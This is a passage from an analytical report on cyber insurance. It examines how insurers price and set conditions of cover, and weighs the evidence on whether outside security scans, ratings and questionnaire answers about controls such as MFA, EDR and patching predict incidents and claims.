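Insurers had little evidence for any of these numbers. In 56 filings explaining their rates to the regulator, only a few relied confidently on their own experience. Some used published surveys. One estimated its loss trend from ten years of claims against people who manage pension and benefit plans, reasoning that those policies had similar limits to its cyber policies. Several studied their main competitors' rates, or, in the slides' paraphrase, "We're using someone else's guess." Similar prices across the market are therefore not independent evidence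 that the prices are right.

Interviews suggest that underwriters gave security modest weight when setting prices. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, spoke to nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market while cover was still plentiful. The underwriters gave discounts for a good overall impression of an applicant's security, but could not put a value on any single control. One said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs", meaning records of activity on the company's systems. Another said that certification to a security standard did not earn a massive discount. Woods and Moore also cite Franke's interviews with 15 insurance professionals in Sweden, where many insurers offered discounts in principle but not in practice.

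Discounts of this size are unlikely to change what companies do. Most controls cost far more than they save in premiums, and many discounts go to companies that already have the control. Woods and Moore compare the idea that such discounts encourage security to claiming that cinemas promote higher education by selling cheap tickets to students.

More recent evidence appears in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives. The evidence is a 2025 study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, which Ning summarizes in the report. Ning obtained data on American companies from one of the largest insurance brokers, covering contracts from 2019 to 2022 and including security scores from an outside scanning firm. For 2021 and 2022, the data also included a survey in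 which companies assessed their own security, which allowed Ning to separate the companies that wanted cover from those that got it.

The self-assessment helped predict which companies obtained cover. The outside score didn't help predict this and had no meaningful effect on the premium. Insurers mainly limited their exposure by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large companies. Even at the height of the hard market, the applicant's own account seems to have influenced insurers more than an independent measurement did.

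This may have been reasonable, because insurers in those years cared most about MFA and backups, and a questionnaire covers both better than an external scan does. Ning notes that usually only large insurers had access to the scores. Scoring firms also adjust some scores after an incident, so a score can look more useful in old data than it was to an underwriter at the time. The results come from a single broker and don't show whether the self-assessment changed the premium as well as the decision to insure.

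In the same data, companies with past incidents or worse outside scores were more likely to buy cover, which is consistent with adverse selection, one of the two problems economists expected. The other was moral hazard, but Ning found no evidence in either scores or incidents that companies became riskier after they bought insurance. That is more encouraging than most models of moral hazard would predict, although insurers were also imposing new requirements in those years, which could have offset any tendency to relax.

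### Conditions of cover

Insurers have more influence when they can refuse an applicant. In the Geneva Association report, Rishi Baviskar of the insurer Allianz describes two applicants that were refused. One was a financial company with inadequate protection for its computers and network. The other was an airport that lacked MFA for remote access, managed its backups badly and did little to check its suppliers.

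A company that fails such a test loses all of its cover, which is a much bigger penalty than a slightly higher premium. It may also lose business, because some companies buy cyber insurance only to satisfy a contract with a customer. Price can be a weak incentive by comparison. In Pain and Romanosky's example, saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend $100,000 on security.

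Surveys suggest that insurers' requirements change what companies buy. Sophos, a security company, reported in 2024 that 76 per cent of the companies it surveyed had spent more on security to apply for insurance. Delinea, another security company, found that about 96 per cent of those in its own survey had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. However, both firms sell such products, and a purchase does not prove that the buyer installed the product everywhere or used it properly.

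Once the policy has started, the insurer has less power. Woods and Moore found that security exclusions like those in early policies, which might exclude companies that fail to install patches, had become rare. The evidence is mixed, because the slides from the filings list "disregard for computer security" among the common exclusions. But the published analysis of the same filings found that the most common exclusions were not specific to computers and covered matters such as fraud and deliberate lawbreaking.

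Woods and Moore suggest that brokers are one reason. A broker usually earns a percentage of the premium, and so gains more by negotiating broader cover than by getting a lower price in return for stricter duties. Insurers also want customers to trust them to pay. Few companies follow every security procedure, and an insurer that looked for lapses after each attack could probably find one. Doing so might weaken the incentive to comply, as Woods and Moore argue has happened in the card industry, where investigators have found nearly every victim of a major card theft to be in breach of the industry's security rules.

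### Why insurers check small companies less

The $153 policy was for small businesses, and its price largely explains why the insurer asked them so little. The expected loss accounts for $99.60, leaving about $54 for profit and any costs the formula does not cover elsewhere. A single phone call with a security specialist could use up that $54. At the same margin, a $25,000 premium would leave $8,750, enough for several meetings and an outside report.

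Competition adds to the problem. Participants in the focus group said that there were too many small applicants to examine individually, and that these companies saw close scrutiny as an obstacle to buying. An insurer may therefore have only the application form to go on. A claims specialist said that too many questions make the form onerous, "but if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you." According to Pain and Romanosky, small companies also find the technical language hard to follow and struggle to work out which controls matter, let alone prove that they have them.

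Stricter requirements can also leave small companies without any cover. Adriko and Nurse cite research by Mott and colleagues, who warn that mandatory controls may put insurance out of reach for many businesses. *Insurance and enterprise*, an interview study of ransomware cover, concludes that tight underwriting inhibits insurers' own business as well as their customers'.

At the bottom of the market, insurers offer cyber policies to individuals. *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, by Jain, Hrle and Woods, examined 50 British and American home and cyber policies. It found that the median cyber policy cost $99 a year, and it found no evidence of discounts for customers who used antivirus software or MFA.

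Underwriters give large companies more attention but do not always get better data about them. These companies may give presentations, supply reports and let the underwriter question their head of security. A member of the focus group who trains insurers and their clients said that impressions from these conversations were "at least as important" as anything measurable. For example, an underwriter might notice that the head of security referred to outdated technology. Yet Woods and Moore found that brokers often pushed underwriters to assess large clients in meetings or by phone, without a completed form, and that some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

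This makes it harder to learn from claims, because an insurer can compare thousands of completed forms with later losses more easily than it can compare underwriters' memories of meetings. One of the Lloyd's underwriters thought that standard forms could be the basis for an "analytic database", but saw large companies moving towards meetings and calls instead. Insurers may therefore have the least usable records of what they knew when they agreed to cover the companies whose claims cost most.

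### Learning from changes and claims

Insurers in the focus group collected little or no information about a customer between the start of the policy and its renewal. A customer usually had to report an acquisition only if it exceeded a threshold, such as 15 per cent of revenue. An underwriter gave the example of a university that buys a small payment processor. The university's risk changes a great deal, but the insurer might never hear about the purchase.

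Renewal was often no more thorough. Even large companies might tell the insurer only whether their business had changed and whether they had made a claim. One underwriter argued that a company that had not improved its security in 12 months should pay more, because attackers' methods would have advanced, but conceded that a rise of 5 or 10 per cent would lose the customer, "because someone will just underwrite it at the price that we did last year."

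Companies that improved their security could not count on a lower premium either. Ola Sage's company adopted the NIST framework, and its premium rose by 12 per cent that year. The filings suggest this was not just bad luck, since none of the 34 questionnaires mentioned the framework, although insurers told Romanosky and colleagues that they were starting to include it.

These practices date from before the hard market, and many insurers now scan their customers during the year. Customers may still be reluctant to share what they know. Pain and Romanosky report that some worry sensitive information about their security will affect their future price and cover. That fear is rational for a customer with poor security, because risk-based pricing is meant to charge riskier customers more.

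An insurer should learn much more from a claim, because investigators then examine the company's systems from the inside. Claims specialists in the focus group said they could obtain plenty of information at this stage and compare it with the original application. But the market's standard claims platform had no easy way to record the type of attack or the malicious software involved, so staff sent these details by email. As a result, an insurer could not easily search its own claims to find out which weaknesses had cost it most.

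In the United States, lawsuits create a further obstacle. A breached company may face claims from customers and questions from regulators, and a frank report on what went wrong could help its opponents. Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients from disclosure, and it may also cover an investigator's findings if the lawyer commissioned them in order to give legal advice. Victims therefore often call a law firm first. Pain and Romanosky note that law firms tend to run the emergency hotlines for this reason, and that the company's lawyer often chooses and hires the investigators.

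The insurer usually pays for the investigation but may learn little from it. Pain and Romanosky, drawing on 2023 research led by Woods, report that legal and contractual complications can discourage investigators from recording their steps or producing a formal report. These complications can also restrict access to any documents that exist. Outside firms that run a victim's computer systems also have a reason to withhold information, since they may have let the attacker in.

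This seems to contradict the focus group, whose members said access to data after an incident was not a problem. Part of the explanation may be that they worked in Britain, although they also dealt with American business. They were also describing what they needed to settle a claim, which requires establishing what happened, whether the policy covers it and what it will cost. To improve the application form, an insurer also needs to know which control failed and whether the applicant had said it was in place. None of the studies measures how often insurers lack this information.

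Each insurer sees only a fraction of all attacks, so insurers could fill gaps in their records by combining them. Nurse and colleagues asked the focus group about a shared database, and nobody thought it would work or was comfortable contributing to it. An underwriter described an insurer's accumulated data as its "competitive advantage", and an actuary asked why a company that had invested heavily to become a market leader should help others compete with it. Some customers were so protective of their information that they hesitated to send it even to their own broker.

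## Whether outside scans predict security incidents

An outside scan avoids several problems with application forms. It takes the same measurements of every company, needs no help from the applicant and leaves a record that the insurer can later compare with claims. Since about 2015, researchers have tested whether companies with poor scan results later have more security incidents.

### From internet addresses to a score

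The scanning firm first has to work out which systems belong to the company. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight, a large seller of security scores, did this in 2015. A researcher started from the company's main web domain, used financial filings to find its subsidiaries, and then searched the internet registries, which record who holds each block of internet addresses. A second researcher checked the result. By then Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, 42 per cent of all addresses in the older IPv4 system, and could observe almost 37,000 organisations.

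Next, software contacts each address to see which services respond. Websites, email and remote login each use their own numbered channels, called ports, and Bitsight's scans tried 250 ports about once a month. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) reports that both Bitsight and FICO, the credit-scoring company, now build security ratings with ZMap, a scanner that can cover the whole internet.

The firm then checks the replies for known problems. A server's reply often includes the name and version of its software, which the firm can look up in catalogues of published flaws. Bitsight also tested for bugs such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read a server's memory, and checked whether the digital certificates that prove a website's identity had expired. It treated some services as risky even when their software had no known flaw. Telnet, an old form of remote login, sends passwords unencrypted, so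 a company that leaves it open to the internet gets a lower score.

Scoring firms also look for signs that a company's systems have already been compromised. Computers in a botnet, a network of infected machines that criminals control remotely, regularly contact internet domains for instructions. A Bitsight supplier worked out which domains some botnets would try, registered them and recorded which companies' computers connected to them.

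Finally, the firm adjusts for size, for example by counting infections per employee, and combines the results into a score. Bitsight's score runs from 250 to 900, with higher being better, and its rival SecurityScorecard gives grades from A to F. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) quotes both companies' claims. Bitsight says the risk of a publicly disclosed breach is five times higher for companies scoring 400 or below than for those scoring 700 or above. SecurityScorecard says the risk is 13.8 times higher for companies graded F than for those graded A.

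### Tests against real incidents

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast security incidents using only outside data. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five were signs of mismanagement, such as untrusted certificates and badly configured mail servers, and one was the organisation's size. The rest came from daily counts of how many of its IP addresses appeared on public blacklists for sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks.

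They matched these measurements to more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. It identified 90 per cent of the victims and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other organisations. At a stricter setting, it identified 88 per cent of the victims and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the others.

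The measurements that predicted best alone were how long an organisation's bad spells on the blacklists lasted and how often they came back. Signs of mismanagement predicted worst alone, but they improved the forecast when combined with the other measurements. Liu and colleagues suggest that how quickly an organisation cleans up reflects its people and processes, which change more slowly than attackers' methods.

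The test was easier than the one an insurer faces. Most of the incidents came from one database. More than half of the cases used from it were attacks on web applications, and many others were defacements, in which intruders replace a web page. Few of these would have cost as much as a ransomware attack. The comparison group was a random sample of about 2.9 million holders of internet addresses, many of them presumably small and obscure. Hacked organisations that make the news differ from them in many ways, so the model may partly have learned to recognise prominent organisations.

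Edwards and colleagues used Bitsight's 2015 data to study botnet infections instead of reported breaches. File sharing over BitTorrent was by far the strongest signal. Its rank correlation with infections per employee was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. The other four measures, which covered encryption errors and exposed services, had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.18, ignoring sign. Together, the five measures explained 46 per cent of the variation in infection rates.

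Shared files often contain malicious software, so the file-sharing result may partly reflect staff infecting their own computers, and it provides little evidence about the value of scanning servers. Edwards and colleagues also averaged everything over the same year, so they tested correlation more than prediction. They attribute the link between expired certificates and botnets to badly run security teams that leave both problems unfixed, and don't claim that an expired certificate lets a botnet in.

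Claims are a more relevant outcome for an insurer. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, based on an analysis from October 2022, compared companies' Bitsight scores at the start of each year with the attacks they reported to their insurers that year. Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, used its own records for 2018 to 2021 and did not show them to Bitsight. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, a shorter version for customers, mentions data on 365,000 organisations, which makes the sample sound much larger than it was. Only about 12,000 of them matched Marsh McLennan's insurance clients. These gave almost 16,000 company-years and an incident rate of 2.35 per cent, which works out at about 375 incidents.

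| Bitsight score | Likelihood of an incident compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 and above | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer, because the scores came before the incidents and companies reported the incidents to their insurers. However, the paper describes no adjustment for company size or industry. If large companies both score worse and suffer more attacks, some of the difference between the bands reflects size. The paper also doesn't give the number of companies in each band.

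Among Bitsight's measures, its overall score had only the fifth-strongest correlation with incidents. The strongest was how quickly a company patched known flaws, followed by three measures of outdated or suspect software on its devices. Bitsight's formula had given these too little weight. Bitsight planned to use the findings to revise the formula, but the revised score would then need testing on new claims. Bitsight also reports that insurers who write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use its data, though Ning's study of one broker's contracts showed that insurers can use data without basing prices on it.

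A test within a single industry removes one of these doubts. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) studied Bitsight ratings from 2014 to 2019. Its sample included 594 hospitals, and those with low ratings were more likely to suffer a breach, according to Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*.

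In *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) examined whether ordinary business information can help predict incidents. They obtained 527 facts about each company from Carpe Data, a technology supplier to insurers, mostly on matters such as location, opening hours and customer reviews. Every company in the data had suffered at least one incident in the year studied, so the model could sort incidents by type, such as data breaches or extortion, but could not distinguish companies that had incidents from those that did not.

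Even at that task, the extra facts helped only a little. The study's main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the real cases and raises fewer false ones. The best model scored 0.644, compared with less than 0.63 for models that used only industry and revenue. The models with the extra facts scored more than 0.88 on their training data, so much of what they learned did not carry over to new cases. Location was among the most useful facts, perhaps because some states have stricter laws on reporting incidents, and a model that learns where companies have to report breaches would not help an insurer much.

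All of these studies have some connection to a company that sells scores or data.

| Study | Outcome | Connection to a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Publicly reported incidents | Two authors worked at QuadMetrics, which sold security scores |
| Edwards and colleagues | Botnet infections | Bitsight supplied the data, and one author worked there at the time |
| Marsh McLennan | Attacks reported to insurers | Bitsight supplied the scores and published the paper |
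| Choi and Johnson | Hospital data breaches | The ratings were Bitsight's; both authors worked at universities |
| Guo and colleagues | Type of incident | Carpe Data supplied the business facts; an actuarial society funded two of the authors |

A seller has little reason to publish a test in which its score fails to predict incidents, so the published results probably look somewhat better than the full set would. A study's connection to a seller doesn't make its findings wrong, however, and university researchers worked on four of the five studies.

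### What 90 per cent means when incidents are rare

A test that catches 90 per cent of victims sounds close to certain, yet most of the companies it flags will have no incident. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies have one each year, close to the rate in the Marsh McLennan data. Of 1,000 companies, 20 will be victims, and the test flags 18 of them. With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, it also flags 98 of the other 980:

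share of flagged companies with an incident = 18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 18 ÷ 116 = 16 per cent

Liu and colleagues point out that overall accuracy is misleading here. The test classifies 900 of the 1,000 companies correctly, or 90 per cent. A rule that classified every company as safe would be right about 980 of them but would miss every company that had an incident.

When incidents are this rare, false alarms matter more than missed victims. At the stricter setting, which detects 88 per cent of victims and wrongly flags 4 per cent of other companies, the test flags only about 57 companies in 1,000, and 31 per cent of those have an incident. If 0.5 per cent of companies had an incident each year, the original setting would flag 104 companies in 1,000 to find four or five victims.

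Even so, such a test would be very useful to an insurer. Only 2 of the 884 unflagged companies have an incident, so a flagged company is almost 70 times as likely to have one. If every claim cost $250,000, the expected loss would be about $38,800 for a flagged company and less than $600 for an unflagged one.

The claims in the Marsh McLennan study show a far smaller gap, with the worst band 4.8 times as risky as the best. Some of the difference between the studies must come from the companies they compared. Marsh McLennan's clients had all bought cyber insurance, and underwriters had turned some applicants away, while Liu and colleagues compared victims with address holders of every kind. The smaller ratio is probably the better guide for an insurer.

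If companies in the top band had a 1.5 per cent chance of an incident in a year, those in the bottom band would have a 7.2 per cent chance. That difference could justify charging the bottom band more. It could also help the insurer choose which applicants to examine by hand, since examining 116 costs much less than examining 1,000. But it is weak grounds for refusing anyone automatically, because about 93 in 100 companies in the bottom band would get through the year without an incident.

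### Attacks that leave nothing to scan

Scans are best suited to finding software flaws that attackers can reach from the internet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in through a software flaw in 32 per cent of the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025, more than by any other route. ComplexDiscovery cites 40 per cent for IBM's own cases. Most intrusions in both sets of cases began some other way.

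Phone calls that trick staff into granting access accounted for 11 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and phishing emails for 6 per cent. Another 10 per cent began with access that an earlier intruder had already gained. Among ransomware attacks that share was 30 per cent, double the 2024 figure. Attackers also stole the tokens and cookies that keep users logged in, which let them bypass standard defences. A scan might detect an earlier infection if the infected machine contacted a botnet, but it would not detect a stolen password or help-desk staff who are easily tricked.

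Payment fraud doesn't require a break-in, because a criminal can trick an employee into paying a forged invoice. Scoring firms check email settings that make a company's own address harder to forge, but a criminal can write from a lookalike address instead.

Outside scans can also miss risks that come through suppliers. In 2025, attackers used keys stolen from software suppliers to break into the systems of the suppliers' customers. Earlier, intruders had used a supplier's stolen login to enter the network of the American retailer Target and exposed the card details of 40 million customers. Liu and colleagues gave Target a risk score of 0.84, just under their example threshold of 0.85. They argue that lax control of suppliers can show up in other measurements. Target's score fits that idea, although one case cannot establish it.

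Scans also provide little information about how much an incident will cost. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now try to destroy backups, so victims must pay or rebuild. Two companies with the same outside score can therefore have very different losses, depending on whether their backups survive. The Marsh McLennan study counted incidents, so it cannot show whether companies with low scores had more expensive ones.

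In a 2020 opinion piece for Insurance Journal, Crabtree, who headed the technology company QOMPLX, compared outside scanning to policing broken windows. Crabtree argued that most major attacks depend on how an intruder moves through the network after getting in, and in particular on the system that controls what each user can access. QOMPLX sold data from inside companies' networks, so it stood to gain from this argument, but Mandiant's cases support much of it.

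The objection is weaker if scan results mainly reflect how well a company is managed. A team that lets certificates expire may also neglect its backups, so a scan can predict losses from weaknesses it never detected. But this signal may become less reliable once companies clean up their exposed systems to improve their scores, an example of Goodhart's law.

### When the scan covers the wrong systems

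An accurate scan can still describe the wrong company, because no global directory records who uses each internet address. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, explain that registries often list only the internet provider, so most smaller organisations don't appear in them. Larger ones aren't required to keep their entries up to date. Cloud companies also move addresses rapidly from one customer to another, which makes it harder to tell who is using them.

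Inconsistent names also make it harder to match incidents to organisations' addresses. *STRisk* (2024), another attempt to predict breaches from outside data, found that victims' names in incident reports generally differed slightly from those in the American registry. Large corporations may register addresses under several names, and Liu and colleagues treated each name as a separate organisation.

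The reverse error appears in the same study. Hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio. The site's address belonged to Linode, a cloud hosting company, and the researchers could not separate the city from Linode's other customers, so they labelled Linode's whole network as the victim. They knew this was wrong but kept such cases because they would otherwise have had too few. An insurer that made the same mistake could charge a careful company more because its neighbours' security is poor, or approve a careless one because its host is well run.

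This affects small companies most, since many have no addresses of their own. Sarabi and colleagues propose starting from the company's web domain, which belongs to only one organisation. Their software visits the website and records the technologies the site uses, from payment tools to protection against automated traffic. It found 55 technologies on the site of 23andMe, a genetic testing company.

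The software obtained usable data from more than 95 per cent of the websites it tried, and Sarabi and colleagues describe the resulting forecasts as highly accurate. All three researchers also worked on the 2015 study, and Karir works for SignetRisk Analytics, a risk-analysis firm. Their method solves the problem of ownership, but a website may reveal even less than a full scan about the systems a company runs its business on. They also found that ransomware victims differ from breached companies in general, so a model trained on all breaches may wrongly estimate the risk of ransomware, which has cost insurers the most.

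### How quickly a result expires

A scan checks software against a list of known flaws, so its results go out of date when someone discovers a new one. Google's threat researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released.

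The average of a week early covers only flaws that somebody has exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can lower it a lot. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. Their share of all disclosures rose from less than 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, so attackers still left the great majority alone.

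*The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), an unsigned analysis, cites a Rapid7 figure for the average time before a serious flaw enters the American government's list of flaws under attack, which also fell, from 61 days to 28.5. This figure should be higher than Google's because a flaw is listed only once there is evidence of an attack, which usually takes time to emerge. Both figures suggest that a clean scan goes out of date sooner than it used to, though neither measures exactly how soon.

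An insurer that scans monthly relies on results about two weeks old on average, and one that scans only at renewal relies on results about six months old. More frequent scans help with flaws that are already public but cannot find those that only attackers know about. A scan's list of products stays useful for longer, because when a flaw becomes public, the insurer can search its records and, that same day, warn every customer who runs the affected product.

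Signs of how well a company is managed also seem to change slowly. Liu and colleagues' forecasts were about as good over twelve months as over one, and Edwards and colleagues found that their measures varied little during the year. A score based on these signs could therefore remain informative long after a list of the company's flaws had gone out of date.

AI has since shortened the time that attackers need after a flaw becomes public. In April 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos turned published flaws into working attacks within hours under controlled conditions. xm4ch1ne cautions that such a demonstration doesn't measure the time to the first real attack. AI doesn't explain most of the earlier decline. Kutscher reports that attackers were already using AI tools in 2025, but attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures.

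The opinion piece *AI Systems Reshape Cyber Insurance Risk*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that yearly applications and renewals are too slow for threats that develop in hours. It also warns that one flaw in widely used software could hit thousands of an insurer's customers at once. Daily scans would do little about the second problem, because every customer might pass on the morning of the attack.

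The effect on scores is harder to predict. In the Marsh McLennan data, patching speed had the strongest link with incidents, but those incidents date from 2018 to 2021, when a company that patched within a week or two often did so before attackers struck. If working attacks now arrive within hours, the difference in incidents between companies that patch in a day and the rest may grow, while patching in two weeks rather than two months may hardly matter.

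## Which security measures went with fewer claims

Outside scans miss most of what happens within a company. Insurers and brokers can see more because they have both their customers' answers about internal controls and the claims that followed. Mauro and Grossman say insurers are among the few organisations that can see how controls affect outcomes. Since 2023, several have published comparisons of controls and claims, usually without the underlying data.

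### Questionnaire answers and claims

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, matched answers to the broker's self-assessment form with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. In that year 9.6 per cent of companies had an event, meaning they made a claim or notified their insurer of an incident that caused no insured loss. The study examined how often attacks succeed, so it left out backups and response planning, which mainly affect the cost of an attack.

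The analysts turned each answer into a yes or a no and calculated its "signal strength":

signal strength = share of "no" companies with an event ÷ share of "yes" companies with an event

A signal strength of 2 means that companies without the control had events twice as often as companies with it. A value below 1 means that companies with the control had events more often. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume the overall rate of 9.6 per cent applies to every question.

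| Control the company reported | Signal strength | Answered yes | Event rate if yes | Event rate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 18% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11% |
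| Yearly phishing tests | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 12% |

Hardening means applying secure settings to every machine, and the question was about software that restores those settings automatically. Marsh McLennan (2023) said in its press release that companies with such techniques were "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident. However, the comparison depends on the 4 per cent of companies that answered no. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 companies with about 18 events, so a few events more or fewer would change the ratio substantially. Marsh McLennan doesn't give the number of companies or a margin of error. It also picked the strongest results from a long list of questions, so the reported ratios are more likely to have been inflated by chance.

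A "no" to the hardening question should alarm an underwriter, but a "yes" lowers the estimated risk only from 9.6 to 8.1 per cent. The question about high-severity flaws has a much lower signal strength but divides the market better. If both links were causal, hardening the remaining 40 companies would prevent about 15 of the 96 events among 1,000 companies, while getting every company to patch high-severity flaws within a week would prevent about 46.

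The target for critical flaws was more weakly associated with fewer claims, which is odd because those flaws are worse. A company that aims to fix even lesser flaws within a week is probably unusually well staffed, so the answers may reflect staffing more than the benefit of patching. Both questions also asked about targets, which a company can set without meeting them.

MFA did surprisingly badly. Its signal strength was 1.25 when required for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators' accounts, and 0.84 for the most sensitive data and systems. Taken literally, the 0.85 means that companies that used MFA for administrators had 18 per cent more events than companies that didn't. Answering yes to all three questions had a signal strength of 1.44, and Marsh McLennan concluded that MFA has a strong effect only when a company uses it broadly.

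The figures don't fit that conclusion well, although it makes technical sense because an intruder needs only one unprotected login. The question about sensitive systems begins "In addition to the capabilities listed above", so a company should say yes only if it has all three kinds of MFA. The 0.84 and the 1.44 should then describe nearly the same companies. Many companies may have answered inconsistently, or the 1.44 may compare full MFA with none at all. In the second case, companies with partial MFA must have had fewer events than those with full MFA, which contradicts the conclusion.

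Nobody checked these answers, yet most of the questions in the published ranking still separated companies with more events from companies with fewer. Self-reports are therefore somewhat informative, and the insurers in Ning's study had some reason to rely on them more than on outside scores, as they seem to have done. False answers may even make the link between security measures and events look weaker than it is. For example, if another 40 companies in every 1,000 lacked hardening but claimed to have it, and had events as often as the 40 that admitted lacking it, the true signal strength would be about 7.

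Other errors could exaggerate a link or reverse it. Marsh McLennan doesn't state whether companies filled in the form before their events. A company that installed MFA after an attack and then answered yes would be counted as having had MFA when it was attacked. Publishing the ranking could also make the questions less useful, since applicants can now see which answers go with fewer claims.

### When nearly everyone has the control

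By 2025 many of the yes-or-no questions did little to distinguish companies from one another. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports from Marsh McLennan's follow-up study that adoption of endpoint detection and response (EDR) had risen from 82 to 91 per cent in two years, and that MFA was close to universal. The share of companies with a target for patching critical flaws had risen from 53 to 89 per cent. Insurers' demands probably caused some real improvement, but a patching target is also one of the easiest things to add to a form.

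The follow-up therefore looked more closely at how companies ran their controls. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the likelihood of a breach was 10 per cent lower for each additional 25 per cent of computers covered by EDR, and 9 per cent lower with phishing-resistant MFA than with other MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that companies did better when they set EDR to block attacks, automated their patching and trained staff realistically. Realistic training mattered more than frequent training.

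These differences are much smaller than those found in 2023. If the 10 per cent reductions compound, going from no EDR to full coverage would lower the likelihood by 34 per cent, whereas the 2023 signal strength for endpoint security implied a 55 per cent reduction. Small differences are also easier to explain by something other than the control. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious event, although rehearsing doesn't keep attackers out. Marsh McLennan suggests that rehearsals lead companies to improve their other defences. It is just as possible that well-run companies are more likely to rehearse.

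The new questions are at least easier to verify. An insurer with inside data could check what share of a company's computers run EDR and whether the software is set to block, but it would struggle to verify an answer such as "we have EDR".

### What other studies agree on

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security controls to real incidents or losses. Eleven came from industry, and Woods and Seymour both worked at Coalition, whose data they included. Because the studies used different methods, the review compared how controls ranked within each study. Reducing the attack surface (the systems and services an intruder can reach) ranked first, and patching quickly ranked second. Coalition reported in 2023 that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim, and that those running software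 its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

Patching speed was also among the strongest predictors of incidents in the Bitsight study, so both scans and questionnaires support that result. The first-place ranking of attack surface is harder to interpret because Woods and Seymour grouped Marsh McLennan's question about software that enforces settings with other studies' counts of open ports. Attack surface also partly reflects an organisation's size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

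The review also found seemingly conflicting evidence on MFA. A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent, yet it ranked last among the controls in Marsh McLennan's data. Both findings can be true, because a company may protect 195 of its 200 accounts almost perfectly and still be breached through one of the other five. Large companies may also face attackers with the resources to get around MFA. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), which collects observations from investigators and police, warns that attackers routinely bypass weak forms of MFA, such as codes sent by text message or email.

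### Careful companies and selected customers

Another study in the review shows how these comparisons can mislead. Among ransomware victims, 69 per cent of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. MFA does not restore encrypted files, but Woods and Seymour suggest that companies with MFA tend to have better security in general, including whatever helped them recover. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so every signal strength may include the effect of other controls at the same companies.

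Company size can also distort these comparisons. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that Coalition found companies whose VPN login page was open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident. A VPN (virtual private network) lets staff connect to the company's network from elsewhere. Companies with exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times as likely to have an incident. But larger companies are probably more likely to run such systems, and they claim more often anyway. In Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*, Coalition's claim frequency is 5.72 per cent for companies with revenue above $100 million and 1.21 per cent for those below $25 million. That gap is about as wide as the one between Bitsight's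 best and worst bands. Unless an insurer adjusts for size, it cannot tell how much closing the login page would reduce a company's risk.

Insured companies are also unusual. Pain and Romanosky estimate that around 10 per cent of small and medium-sized companies worldwide have cyber insurance, and underwriters turn some applicants away. This selection can distort the apparent value of the controls that insurers care about most. If an insurer normally insists on MFA, a company that gets cover without it is probably low-risk for another reason, such as having a small and simple network. Among insured companies, MFA could then look useless or even harmful, although it protects everyone who has it. This may partly explain Marsh McLennan's strange result.

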